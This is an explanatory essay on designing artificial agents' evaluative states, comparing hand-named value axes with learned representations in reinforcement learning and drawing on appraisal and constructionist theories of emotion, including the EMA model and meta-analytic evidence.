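# Hand-specified value axes and learned representations in the design of artificial agents

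## What an agent's evaluative state is and how its axes can be chosen

An artificial agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a robot that looks after a house or a program that plays a game. To choose, it needs an internal measure of how good or bad the available situations and actions are for its purposes. The part of its internal state that holds this measure is called its evaluative state. A designer can build an evaluative state from dimensions with human names, such as safety or curiosity, and fix them before training starts. Or the designer can let training produce whatever internal variables lead to good performance, then try to work out what they stand for. Designers face this choice in robotics, emotion modelling and language model training.

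### Reward, value and the weighted sum

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives immediately after taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy, its rule for picking actions. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A robot that spends a minute locking windows may earn no reward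 in that minute, but the action can still have a high value because it prevents a burglary.

The reward usually comes from outside the agent, from a rule that the designer wrote or from a person's judgement. The value function is the agent's own estimate, so it belongs to the evaluative state. In ordinary reinforcement learning this estimate is a single number, so the evaluative state has one axis, or dimension along which situations score higher or lower. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case, where the reward and the value estimate are both lists of numbers with one entry per objective. The component that produces the entry for an axis is that axis's scorer.

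A list of scores does not yet settle what to do, because one action may be better on safety and another on curiosity. The simplest remedy is a weight vector, a list of numbers that says how much each axis counts:

overall value = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

Hayes and colleagues assume the weights are positive and sum to 1. Each weight is the amount that one unit of score on its axis adds to the total.

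For example, a household robot with three axes (safety, curiosity and company) might have to choose between two actions for the evening. The table gives the robot's scores for each action and the action's overall value under two weight vectors.

| Action | Safety | Curiosity | Company | Overall value, weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Overall value, weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the windows | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
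| Explore the attic | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.56 |

Under the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), locking the windows scores 0.40 − 0.06 + 0 = 0.34 and exploring the attic scores −0.20 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.09, so the robot locks the windows. Under (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the totals are 0.02 and 0.56, so it explores the attic. An observer can explain the first choice by comparing the weighted scores on each axis. Locking the windows scores 0.60 higher on safety, while exploring the attic scores 0.33 higher on curiosity and 0.02 higher on company, which leaves the windows 0.25 ahead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this method, called "reward difference explanation", among the established ways of explaining an agent's choice. The observer can also calculate how far the weights could shift before the choice changed. If the weight on company stays at 0.2 and the weights still sum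 to 1, the robot locks the windows as long as the weight on safety is above about 0.39.

In theory, keeping the axes separate has no advantage here, since the designer could add them up beforehand and give the agent only the total. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) agrees but reports that separate objectives often do better in practice, because they make the reward easier to specify. The starting weights in that work come from a logistic regression on a dataset of human preferences, so the designer need not choose them by intuition.

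The weighted sum has a known limitation, which is that it can never select some good compromises. Suppose the robot could also look into the attic from the ladder, with scores of (0.15, 0.3, 0). This compromise scores 0.05 below the average of the other two actions on every axis, so whatever the weights, at least one of those actions has a higher weighted sum. A rule that picks the action with the highest worst score would choose the ladder, because its worst score is 0 and the others have worst scores of −0.2 and −0.4. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that no linear weighting can select some good compromises, and that some preferences, such as "safety first, and curiosity only to break ties", do not reduce to a single number.

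Once the rule is not a plain sum, it also matters when the agent applies it. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of workers who handle toxic substances, where a large dose can do harm within a day and small doses can do harm over months or years. The agent can apply the rule at each step and add up the results, or add up first and apply the rule to the totals. The order doesn't affect which policy is best when the rule is linear, but it can when the rule is a dose-response curve. The household robot keeps to the weighted sum, which is easy to follow and common in practice, but the simplicity of its explanations depends partly on that choice.

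### Who chooses the axes and who computes the scores

Designing an evaluative state involves two choices that people often treat as one: whether its axes are set by hand or learned, and whether the method for scoring a situation on each axis is set by hand or learned. Combining these options gives four possible designs.

In the most traditional design, the designer names each axis and codes a rule to score it. For a safety axis, the rule might add 0.1 for every locked window and subtract 0.5 for an open front door. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks and found that such handcrafted features are widely used. A typical one is the distance between a robot's hand and the table. Anyone who can read the rule can check it, but many things people care about have no obvious rule. For example,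 it is hard to write code that detects when a person is glad of the robot's company.

A designer can still choose and name the axes, such as safety, but have a neural network learn to score them from examples that people have labelled. Bobu and colleagues describe several robots built this way, along with techniques for reducing the number of labels needed. They also report that when people taught a robot its features one at a time, its error relative to the human's own representation was about a third that of a robot working from raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and base their output on those alone, apply the same design to classification. The weakness of this design is that a scorer may not measure what it is named for. For example, a network that learned safety from photographs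 may be responding to daylight.

In the third design, training chooses the axes and people name them afterwards. Bobu and colleagues formalise this. Let φ_R be the robot's learned variables and φ_H the variables a person uses to think about the task. The designer looks for a matrix F that makes Fᵀφ_R as close as possible to φ_H across many situations. If a linear map fits well, the learned variables already contained the human ones, and people can name directions in the robot's internal space after them. If it fits badly, either the information is missing or the network stores it in a form that a linear map can't recover. Finding F takes labelled examples, so this design still needs human work, but later. Bobu and colleagues doubt that human names will fit learned variables by luck. In the robotics literature they reviewed, variables learned without human supervision matched human concepts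 mainly through spurious correlation.

The last design leaves the learned axes unnamed. Lehnert and Littman (2019) give a small example in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves around a grid of nine squares and earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. Only the column matters, so three internal variables, one per column, are enough to predict value. The value of a square is again a weighted sum of these variables, as it was for the household robot, but the variables no longer have meanings assigned by people. A reader can guess the meanings in this example, but nobody could with thousands of variables. Mertens and colleagues point to the extreme version, in which the agent has one variable for every possible state. Any reward function can then be written as a weighted sum, but the weights explain nothing because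 they only list the reward of each state.

Learned axes cannot be combined with hand-coded scorers, because a learned axis is just what its scorer computes. This is one reason people easily confuse the question of how axes are chosen with the question of how they are scored. But an argument against writing scorers by hand does not apply to named axes with learned scorers, and much of the case against "hand-designed" agents consists of such arguments.

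### Three families of named axes

A designer who wants named axes still has to decide what kind of thing the axes should name. The options in the literature fall roughly into three groups.

Affective axes describe the agent's overall condition. The usual pair is valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal, how activated or calm it is. Among the systems covered by *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), valence is the most common dimension and arousal the second, and only one system adds a third, control. Designers mostly derived valence from reward but agreed much less on how to compute arousal. A valence axis derived from reward adds little to the single number that a reinforcement learner already has. If a window starts banging at night, the household robot's state might move to low valence and high arousal, which would indicate that something is wrong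 without identifying the problem.

Appraisal axes describe how an event bears on the agent's goals and means. Two typical axes are relevance, which is whether the event matters to any goal, and control, which is whether the agent can do anything about it. The banging window is relevant and controllable, so the robot should close it. A storm is relevant but beyond the robot's control. These axes do not fit the weighted sum very well, because control over something irrelevant is worth nothing. A sensible rule would multiply the two scores or use one as a condition on the other.

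Motivational axes name the goals themselves, such as security, achievement, safety, curiosity or company. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated household agent seven such axes, adapted from Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values. The weighted sum suits this family best, because a weight can express how much the agent cares about a goal such as security. The paper uses the weight vector as the agent's personality. The scores record what an action changes in the world, and the weights record how much this particular agent cares, so a new set of weights makes a new character.

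One agent can combine these families of axes. Motivational axes can supply the goals, appraisal axes can measure an event against those goals, and affective axes can summarise the outcome.

### What each side hopes to gain

Supporters of named axes want to be able to inspect an agent and correct it. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it ran into a vase instead of swerving. If the robot has only one overall value, it can answer only that swerving would have been worth 3.451 less, which doesn't explain the choice. If it has separate objectives, it might answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. If the robot overestimates the risk to the dog, a score is wrong. If the estimate is right but such a small risk would have been acceptable, a weight is wrong. These faults need different repairs, and a single total doesn't show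 which one has occurred.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people can use this information. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent's value estimate was the sum of six named parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, each from its own neural network. One group saw these parts as bars, one saw maps of what the networks were responding to, one saw both and one saw neither. Participants who saw the bars, with or without the maps, later described the agent's decision-making more accurately than those who did not, but only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. The agent also wrongly predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. Eight participants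 noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. This suggests that named axes may help people find faults, though most participants who saw the bars did not mention this one.

Named axes also give engineers and non-engineers a shared vocabulary. Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who tunes a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable is making trade-offs that someone else should make, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. With separate objectives, the people responsible can directly discuss how to balance flood risk against irrigation. If they change their minds, an agent that has already been learning about every objective can adapt almost immediately, as Vamplew and colleagues note.

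Supporters of learned representations hope for coverage and performance. No designer can list everything that will matter, as even Bobu and colleagues, who are sympathetic to human-readable features, acknowledge. The household robot has no axis for the owner's sleep, so if it wakes the owner by exploring the attic at midnight, its three scores may not change. A learned representation can pick up such a factor if it affected the training signal, even if no one thought of it. However, the network needs a lot of varied data and may learn an accidental correlation that doesn't hold in a new house.

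The dispute reflects two general positions about how to build AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and argues that designers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

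Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when errors have serious consequences, designers should use models that people can understand directly, because an explanation added afterwards can never be fully faithful to the model. Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data have meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and fixing the data.

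Sutton's and Rudin's positions conflict less directly than their tone suggests. In all of Sutton's cases, the measure of success was settled in advance (the game was won or lost, the word was recognised or not), and the human knowledge that failed was about how to succeed. The axes of an evaluative state help to define success itself, and it is not obvious that more computation can supply that definition. Rudin's claim holds where meaningful features are already available. The dispute is over whether anyone can write down such features for "good for this agent". Psychologists argued over a version of this question in their theories of human emotion well before anyone had to build an answer into a machine.

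## Appraisal theory and the case for a fixed set of evaluative questions

Appraisal theory comes closer than any other part of psychology to offering a designer a ready-made list of axes. Its proponents hold that people's emotions depend on how they evaluate what happens to them, and that a small set of questions covers the evaluations that matter. These include whether an event affects anything the person wants, who caused it, and whether the person can do anything about it. Psychologists call the answers appraisals. If the proponents are right, a designer could borrow the list instead of inventing one. The same axes would also work in very different settings, because the questions are about how any event relates to the agent's goals.

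*Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (Bonard and Cortal, 2024) describes the puzzle that led to appraisal theory. The same kind of event can produce different emotions, and different kinds of event can produce the same one. A mouse in the kitchen frightens a person who sees it as a danger and angers a person who sees it as an intruder. Appraisal theorists therefore propose that emotions arise from a person's evaluation of an event. They think this evaluation is fast, often unconscious and sometimes wrong.

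Magda Arnold, whom Reisenzein (2006) regards as the pioneer of appraisal theory in modern psychology, started from a single evaluation of whether something is good or bad. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises her view as being that people approach what they judge beneficial and avoid what they judge harmful. Anger and sadness are both responses to something bad, so this evaluation alone cannot distinguish them. Arnold added further distinctions, such as how hard a thing is to get or avoid. Richard Lazarus, who did most to popularise the approach, gave each emotion a theme, such as imminent danger for fear, a demeaning offence for anger and irrevocable loss for sadness. In *Progress on a cognitive-motivational-relational theory of emotion*, he derives these themes from patterns of answers to simpler questions.

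### One event, several emotions

Suppose a woman misses the train to a job interview. In each version below, this matters to her and is bad for her plans. The versions differ only in why she missed the train and how likely she is to be able to fix the problem.

| Why she missed the train | Can she still get there? | Predicted emotion |
|---|---|---|
| She overslept | No | Guilt |
| A friend who had promised her a lift came late | No | Anger |
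| A storm closed the road to the station | No | Sadness |
| A storm closed the road to the station | Perhaps, by a later train | Fear, probably with some hope |

If she didn't want the job, the theory would predict little emotion in any of these cases.

The predictions in the table follow Smith and Ellsworth (1985), who treated each appraisal as a dimension and each emotion as a region in the resulting space. They proposed eight dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy (whether the outcome is fair) and perceived obstacles. Guilt and anger, for example, are close in pleasantness but differ widely in responsibility.

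Klaus Scherer's component process model adds an order. Scherer describes an emotion as a set of linked changes in appraisal, body, feeling and readiness to act, and appraisal itself as four checks that always run in the same sequence. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, summarise them:

1. Relevance: is the event new, and does it bear on my goals?
2. Implications: what caused it, does it help or hinder me, and how urgent is it?
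3. Coping potential: can anyone control the situation, and do I have the power to?
4. Normative significance: does it fit my own standards and those of other people?

The woman on the platform first notices the train moving, then realizes that the interview is at risk, then thinks of a taxi, and finally reproaches herself for oversleeping. Scherer argues for this order partly on the grounds that working out causes and remedies takes effort, so it makes sense to do it only for events that have already turned out to matter. The model also allows each check to run at three levels, from innate reactions through learned ones to deliberate thought.

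*The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, sorts 22 types of emotion by what a person is reacting to. People judge events against their goals, actions against their standards and objects against their tastes. Suppose a woman misses a train because her friend is late. Missing the train is an undesirable event, so she feels distress. Her friend's lateness is a blameworthy action, so she feels reproach. In this model, anger is distress and reproach together. If she blames herself instead, she feels distress and shame at her own action, which together are remorse. The model is easy to turn into code because each emotion has explicit conditions that a program can test.

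### What people report

Smith and Ellsworth tested their dimensions by asking people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate each experience on the proposed scales. They found six independent dimensions in the ratings. Four were pleasantness, effort, certainty and attention, as proposed. The other two recombined the proposed dimensions of responsibility and control. One distinguished one's own responsibility from another person's, and the other distinguished human control from control by circumstances. The emotions differed systematically on all six dimensions.

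*From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) describes these results in more detail. Pleasantness accounted for the largest share of the differences among the 15 emotions but did little to distinguish the unpleasant ones from each other. Those differed mainly in agency, meaning who was responsible or in control. Even so, shame and guilt had very similar profiles, as did anger and contempt.

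When researchers ask people to recall anger and then rate its cause, the word "anger" already suggests that someone else was at fault. Ellsworth and Smith therefore reversed the procedure. They randomly assigned 240 students to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted one of ten appraisals, such as a time when someone else was responsible for what was happening. The instructions named no emotion. The students then rated how strongly they had felt each of 25 emotions, on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the average ratings for the conditions about agency.

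| Who or what was behind the event | Anger | Guilt | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Another person | 5.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Circumstances beyond anyone's control | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

The highest figure in each column is where the theory predicts, but the differences are only one or two points on a nine-point scale. Most students reported a blend of emotions, and those in the first row reported more sadness than guilt. The result for sadness is also less secure, because events that the students blamed on circumstances were also more unpleasant and involved greater obstacles. The difference in sadness was no longer statistically significant once Ellsworth and Smith corrected for the other appraisals.

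Other predictions failed outright. Recalling an uncertain situation did not produce more fear than recalling a certain one, and the attention conditions did not separate boredom from frustration. The students also did not rate responsibility, control and fairness as distinct. In unpleasant memories, "someone else did it" and "it was unfair" were almost interchangeable. Yet feeling responsible went with more guilt (5.8) than feeling in control (4.2), so the two appraisals may differ in their effects even when people's ratings of them move together. When Ellsworth and Smith repeated the exercise with pleasant memories, they found that positive emotions were less distinct from one another than negative ones.

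Larger samples support the general pattern. Scherer (1997) tested his model's predictions on 2,921 people in 37 countries and found support for many but not all of them. *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies and found that 75% of the links theorists had predicted were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33.

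A correlation of .33 means that one appraisal accounts for about 11% of the variation in how strongly people report an emotion. Correlations for the classic predictions are a little higher. In Yeo and Ong's detailed results, published alongside the paper, guilt correlates at .41 with holding oneself responsible and at about zero with blaming someone else. Anger shows the opposite pattern, with .37 for blaming someone else and .05 for blaming oneself. These are the distinctions in the missed-train table, and they hold up well across studies.

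Other results fit the theories less well. Anger correlates just as strongly with threat (.37) as with blaming someone else, although none of the listed theorists had predicted a link with threat. Several had expected anger to depend on whether the other person acted intentionally, but across three studies that link was weak (.08) and not significant. The studies also disagree far more than chance would explain. About 94% of the variation in the results for anger and blame reflects real differences between studies, so a designer cannot treat .37 as a constant of human psychology. Each correlation also involves a single appraisal, whereas the theories make claims about combinations of appraisals.

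### Do appraisals cause emotions?

Critics can accept these correlations and still doubt that appraisals produce emotions. Most of the evidence comes from people describing past emotions in words, so the ratings may reflect what emotion words mean rather than what causes emotions. People call a feeling "guilt" when they hold themselves responsible, so the link would appear in questionnaires even if the judgement came after the feeling. Scherer and Ceschi add that recall studies depend on long-term memory and that each person recalls a different event. Reversing the procedure only partly addresses the problem of word meaning, because the students still had to pick emotion words to describe how they had felt.

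Studies of live events avoid the problem of memory. Ellsworth and Smith describe an earlier study in which they questioned students just before a midterm exam and again when the grades arrived. As in the recall study, anger went with unpleasantness and with holding someone else responsible, but it no longer went with effort or certainty. They concluded that some appraisals are central to an emotion while others only accompany typical examples of it.

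Experiments offer a more direct test than correlational studies, and Yeo and Ong compared the results of the two. Both classic predictions held. Blaming someone else correlated with anger at .40 in 43 correlational samples, and the correlation in six experimental samples was not significantly different. The link between self-blame and guilt was significantly stronger in the three experiments than in the correlational studies.

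Several other links to anger weakened or vanished in the experiments. In correlational studies, people were angrier when an event mattered more to their goals (.32) and when they felt less able to cope (−.31). Both correlations fell to about zero across five experimental samples. People who felt more in control were less angry in 26 correlational samples (−.19), but the correlation was .48 higher in four experimental samples, which makes it positive. Perhaps people get angry at obstacles they can do something about, but in everyday life the general unpleasantness of being powerless hides this effect.

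These comparisons rest on few experiments. Some researchers manipulated the appraisals and measured the emotions. Others, such as Hemenover and Zhang in 2004, induced the emotions and measured the appraisals, which tests whether emotions influence appraisals. Still, the evidence that appraisals cause emotions is better for "who did this?" than for the rest of the list.

Brain imaging has also been used to study how many dimensions people need to tell emotions apart. In *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, Skerry and Saxe (2015) had people read short descriptions of situations and think about what the characters were feeling. Patterns of activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds carried information about subtle differences between emotions. Skerry and Saxe then compared how well three descriptions of the emotions matched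 those patterns. The first used valence and arousal, the second used a handful of basic emotions such as fear and disgust, and the third used 38 features of the situation, most of them appraisals. The 38 features matched the patterns best.

For every pair of emotions, Skerry and Saxe measured how different the brain patterns were and how different the two emotions should be according to each account. They then correlated the two sets of differences. As they point out, this calculation has no free parameters, so an account with 38 dimensions doesn't fit better than one with two simply because it is larger.

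The participants were thinking about other people's emotions, so the study shows how people organise their knowledge of emotions, which is also what critics say the questionnaires measure. It tells a psychologist little about where anger comes from, but it is more useful to a designer of named axes, which only help if people can understand them. If people already understand each other through features like blame and control, an agent that reports its state in those terms should be easier to follow than one that reports only valence and arousal.

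### Which list, and what kind of link?

A designer who wants to borrow a list of appraisals has to choose among several. Yeo and Ong counted 47 distinct appraisals in the literature. Some differences between the lists are only in wording. *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* (2003) compares four theories, and what one theorist calls valence is called pleasantness by another and intrinsic pleasantness by a third. The lists also differ in substance. Only some theorists include fairness as a separate appraisal, and the students in Ellsworth and Smith's study did not treat it as separate.

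Direct comparisons of the lists have not settled the matter. Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990), in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events*, tested Roseman's predictions for 16 emotions against those of Arnold and Scherer and found support for many of them. Yeo and Ong cut their 47 appraisals to 24 that researchers have studied often enough and that apply in most settings. They worded each as a question with a nine-point scale, such as "To what extent did you think that the situation was fair?" The questions fall into four groups: agency and control, fit with goals and norms, threats and the ability to cope, and how well the person understands the situation. Yeo and Ong chose and grouped them by judgement, without a statistical test of whether 24 is too many or too few. The list gives designers a well-informed starting point, but it does not show that any set of questions is complete.

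The psychologist Agnes Moors has examined the philosophical problem of whether an appraisal can cause an emotion that it is part of. If judging that someone has wronged you is part of being angry, the judgement cannot also cause the anger, any more than having three sides causes a shape to be a triangle. Appraisal theorists can answer with the narrower claim that an appraisal, even if it is one component of an emotion, can cause the other components, such as a racing heart or the urge to shout. Some researchers avoid the issue and claim only that certain appraisals and emotions occur together. Constructionists deny that emotions such as anger are fixed kinds that a pattern of appraisals could identify.

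Moors's problem matters less for an artificial agent than for a person, because the agent's designer decides what the appraisal variables influence. If the code for choosing an action reads the value for control, then control is a cause of the agent's behaviour, whatever its role in human anger. The designer still depends on psychology to know whether the chosen questions pick out differences that ought to change what the agent does.

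### From theory to software

*Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* notes that theorists rarely describe the mental operations behind appraisal as algorithms, so programmers fill the gaps with methods from artificial intelligence. One of the best-developed attempts to implement the theory is EMA (EMotion and Adaptation), which Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch built on Lazarus's ideas. Gratch and Marsella (2004) present appraisal and coping as core parts of how a human-like agent reasons, rather than as a layer of expression added at the end.

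EMA keeps a model of the agent's situation: what has happened, what may happen next, how likely each outcome is, how much the agent wants or fears it, and which actions could change it. The appraisal step reads its values from this model. If EMA controlled a virtual character who had just missed the train, the main variables would work as follows.

| Variable | How EMA computes it | The missed train |
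|---|---|---|
| Desirability | From the value of the goals that the outcome helps or harms | Being late is very bad, because the interview matters |
| Likelihood | From the estimated probability of the outcome | She will probably be late |
| Expectedness | From what the agent had predicted | She had expected to catch the train |
| Causal attribution | From whose action led to the outcome | Her friend came late |
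| Controllability | From whether the agent's own actions could change the outcome | She could take a taxi |
| Changeability | From whether the outcome could change without her | The interviewer might be running late too |

Simple rules turn these values into emotions. A bad outcome produces fear if it is still uncertain, sadness if it is certain, and anger if someone else caused it. The strength of the emotion depends on desirability multiplied by likelihood. If the character would lose 10 units of value by being late, and the probability of being late is 0.7, the fear has a strength of 7. One event can affect several goals and so produce several emotions, which fits the blends that Ellsworth and Smith's students reported.

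The appraisals then guide what Lazarus called coping, the agent's attempt to deal with the situation. When controllability is high, EMA favours changing the world, so the character calls a taxi. If that lowers the probability of being late to 0.2, the next appraisal gives a fear of 2. When controllability is low, EMA favours changing the agent's own attitude, so the character may decide the job was not so attractive, shift the blame or come to believe the interviewer won't mind. Each response changes the model of the situation, which EMA then appraises again.

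This cycle makes EMA more lifelike, but a designer might not want all of it in a working machine. If a household robot copes with a broken window lock by lowering its estimate of the chance of burglary, its evaluative state improves but the house is no safer. Because the variables are named, an observer can at least see that the probability changed without new evidence.

Marsella and Gratch disagree with Scherer about whether the checks run in sequence. Their example is an accident during a laboratory recording, when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor holding an umbrella appeared to go through surprise, fear, readiness to hit the bird, relief and concern for it. Scherer's sequence fits this progression quite well. But in Marsella and Gratch's model, EMA, all the checks are quick and run at the same time, and the emotions change because the actor's understanding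 of the situation changes. She first registers something flying at her and only later realizes that it is a frightened bird.

The video does not show which of the two explanations is correct. Marsella and Gratch admit that models with several interacting processes are hard to prove wrong, since their builders can adjust the interactions to fit almost any sequence. They had also found EMA consistent with people's reports of how they would react to slowly developing situations. This result is encouraging, but it again relies on self-report.

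The main design benefit of EMA's approach is that it separates understanding a situation from evaluating it. The rule for each axis can stay short because most of the complexity is in the model of the situation. If the character gets angry with the wrong person, it probably has a false belief about who caused the delay, and an engineer can correct that belief without changing the rule. The drawback is that someone has to supply the goals, their values and the causal knowledge. If an event affects none of the listed goals, such as the household robot waking its owner, EMA treats it as irrelevant and doesn't assess blame or control.

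## Constructionist theory and what either theory implies for design

Constructionists hold that anger, fear and sadness are categories people learn, and that none of them has a dedicated mechanism in the brain or body. If they are right, the familiar names of emotions do not identify separate mechanisms that a designer can copy. The implications for other named axes, such as safety or control, depend on exactly what the theory denies.

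### Core affect

In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, the psychologist James Russell (2003) begins with core affect, which is simpler than emotion. He defines it as a neurophysiological state that a person can feel directly as pleasant or unpleasant and as energised or sluggish. The first dimension is valence, which runs from agony to ecstasy, and the second is arousal, which runs from sleep to frantic excitement. A person's core affect at any moment is a single point in the space these dimensions form.

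Russell compares core affect to felt temperature, which a person always has, can notice at will, and can feel without any theory of heat. Fear has an object, such as a bear, but core affect need not be about anything, as when someone wakes up feeling low. Hormones, the time of day and a hard week at work can all shift core affect, but people have no direct access to these causes and have to infer them, sometimes wrongly. Russell cites evidence from Winkielman and colleagues that the same shift, produced by stimuli too faint to notice, can seem like a mood in one setting and a liking for a drink in another.

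An emotion requires more than core affect. Suppose again that a woman misses the train to a job interview. The sight of the departing train moves her core affect towards unpleasant and activated. She attributes the change to the train, works out what missing it means for her plans and looks for a taxi. If this combination is close enough to her mental prototype of fear, she also perceives herself as afraid. In Russell's account, none of these processes is specific to fear. They can occur separately or in other combinations, including in states that nobody would call emotions.

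### Barrett's theory of constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who worked with Russell on core affect, gives learned concepts a larger part. Her theory of constructed emotion starts from allostasis, the process by which the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts heart rate, breathing and hormones in advance. For instance, the brain might raise blood pressure just before a person stands up so that they don't feel faint. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, describe a possible mechanism in which the brain sends out predictions about the state of the body and reflexes change the body to match them.

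The person feels some of this regulation as core affect, but the feeling is ambiguous. A pounding heart may come from danger, a sprint or too much coffee. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a recent introduction to constructionism, the brain makes sense of such sensations with concepts learned from past experience and from other people. If the woman on the platform is thinking about the friend who promised her a lift, her brain may apply the concept of anger and prepare her to complain. If she is thinking about the interview, it may apply the concept of fear to much the same sensations.

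In most other theories, people name an emotion after having it. In Barrett's theory, categorisation helps produce the emotion, though it need not be deliberate. Scherer (2022), in *Theory convergence in emotion science is timely and realistic*, quotes her central claim that "the eventual categorization results in an instance of emotion".

Culture matters so much in the theory because children learn emotion concepts from other people. A child hears adults use the word "angry" about a tantrum, a slammed door and a cold silence at dinner, and learns to group them even though they have little in common physically. Russell points out that some languages have no exact equivalents of "fear" and "anger", and that some have no word for emotion. If Barrett is right, people who grow up with different concepts have different emotions, not just different words for the same ones.

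The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that Barrett does not base her theory on rewards and punishers. In Rolls's theory, a reward or a punisher produces an emotion, and the emotion supplies goals for action. Such an emotion is much closer to the evaluative state of a reinforcement learner. Barrett's theory is harder to apply to a program that has no body to regulate, although a household robot does have a battery to keep charged and motors to keep from overheating.

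### What the theory denies and what it keeps

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands et al., 2018) frames the disagreement as a choice between two hypotheses. Under the fingerprint hypothesis, each emotion has its own pattern of bodily activity, which may vary in detail but still identifies the emotion, as a smudged fingerprint can still identify a person. Under the population hypothesis, anger is a collection of varied cases that people group together for some purpose. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh. Each action makes different demands on the heart and lungs, so bodily activity should differ between cases.

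Constructionists therefore deny that each emotion has a fixed signature and that a dedicated mechanism produces it. They also reject the milder view that bodily activity varies but each emotion still has a typical pattern by which an observer could recognise it. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes this as the prototype view. Constructionists accept that people get angry and that their bodies change when they do. They also keep valence and arousal as general properties of any state, whatever people call it.

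Barrett agrees with appraisal theorists that an angry person usually experiences someone else as being at fault, but she takes this as a description of what anger is like. Many appraisal theorists take it as the result of a check that ran first and caused the anger. Siegel and colleagues accordingly group causal appraisal theories with theories of basic emotions, and descriptive ones, including recent work by Ortony and Clore, with constructionism.

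Blame and anger still went together in the experiments that Yeo and Ong compared, which is hard to explain on a purely descriptive reading. A constructionist could reply that asking people to think about who was to blame brings the concept of anger to mind, and that this concept produces the anger.

### Evidence from bodies, faces and brains

Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies, with 8,443 participants, in which researchers induced an emotion and measured the body's response. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level, in standard deviations, for four of the measures.

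| Measure | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Brief sweat responses | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The body clearly responds, but no change is specific to one emotion. Sweat responses are about the same in all five columns, and breathing barely distinguishes happiness from sadness. Even tasks designed to be neutral raised systolic blood pressure by 0.32. The most distinctive figure, for breathing in anger, comes from only five results that disagreed widely, and the figures for blood pressure and breathing in disgust come from two results each. Results for the same emotion also varied. Real differences between studies accounted for about 65% of the variation in heart rate during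 anger and about 83% during fear.

An emotion might still have a signature in the combination of measures, even if no single measure identifies it. Siegel and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the average bodily profiles of 241 groups of participants to distinguish the five emotions and the neutral condition. It was right in 76 cases, or 31.5%. Anger was the most common category, with 75 cases, so labelling every case as anger would have been almost as accurate. The classifier correctly labelled 46 of the anger cases, but it also labelled 43 other cases as anger and identified only 4 of the 37 fear cases.

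This is strong evidence against an easily detectable signature, with some reservations. Most studies took only a few of the measurements, so an algorithm filled in more than half of the values. Laboratory films and memory exercises may also be too mild to produce the full pattern, as the psychologist Robert Levenson has argued. However, Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and concluded that emotions do have distinct bodily patterns. Siegel and colleagues object that the review recorded the most typical response in each category without giving larger studies more weight.

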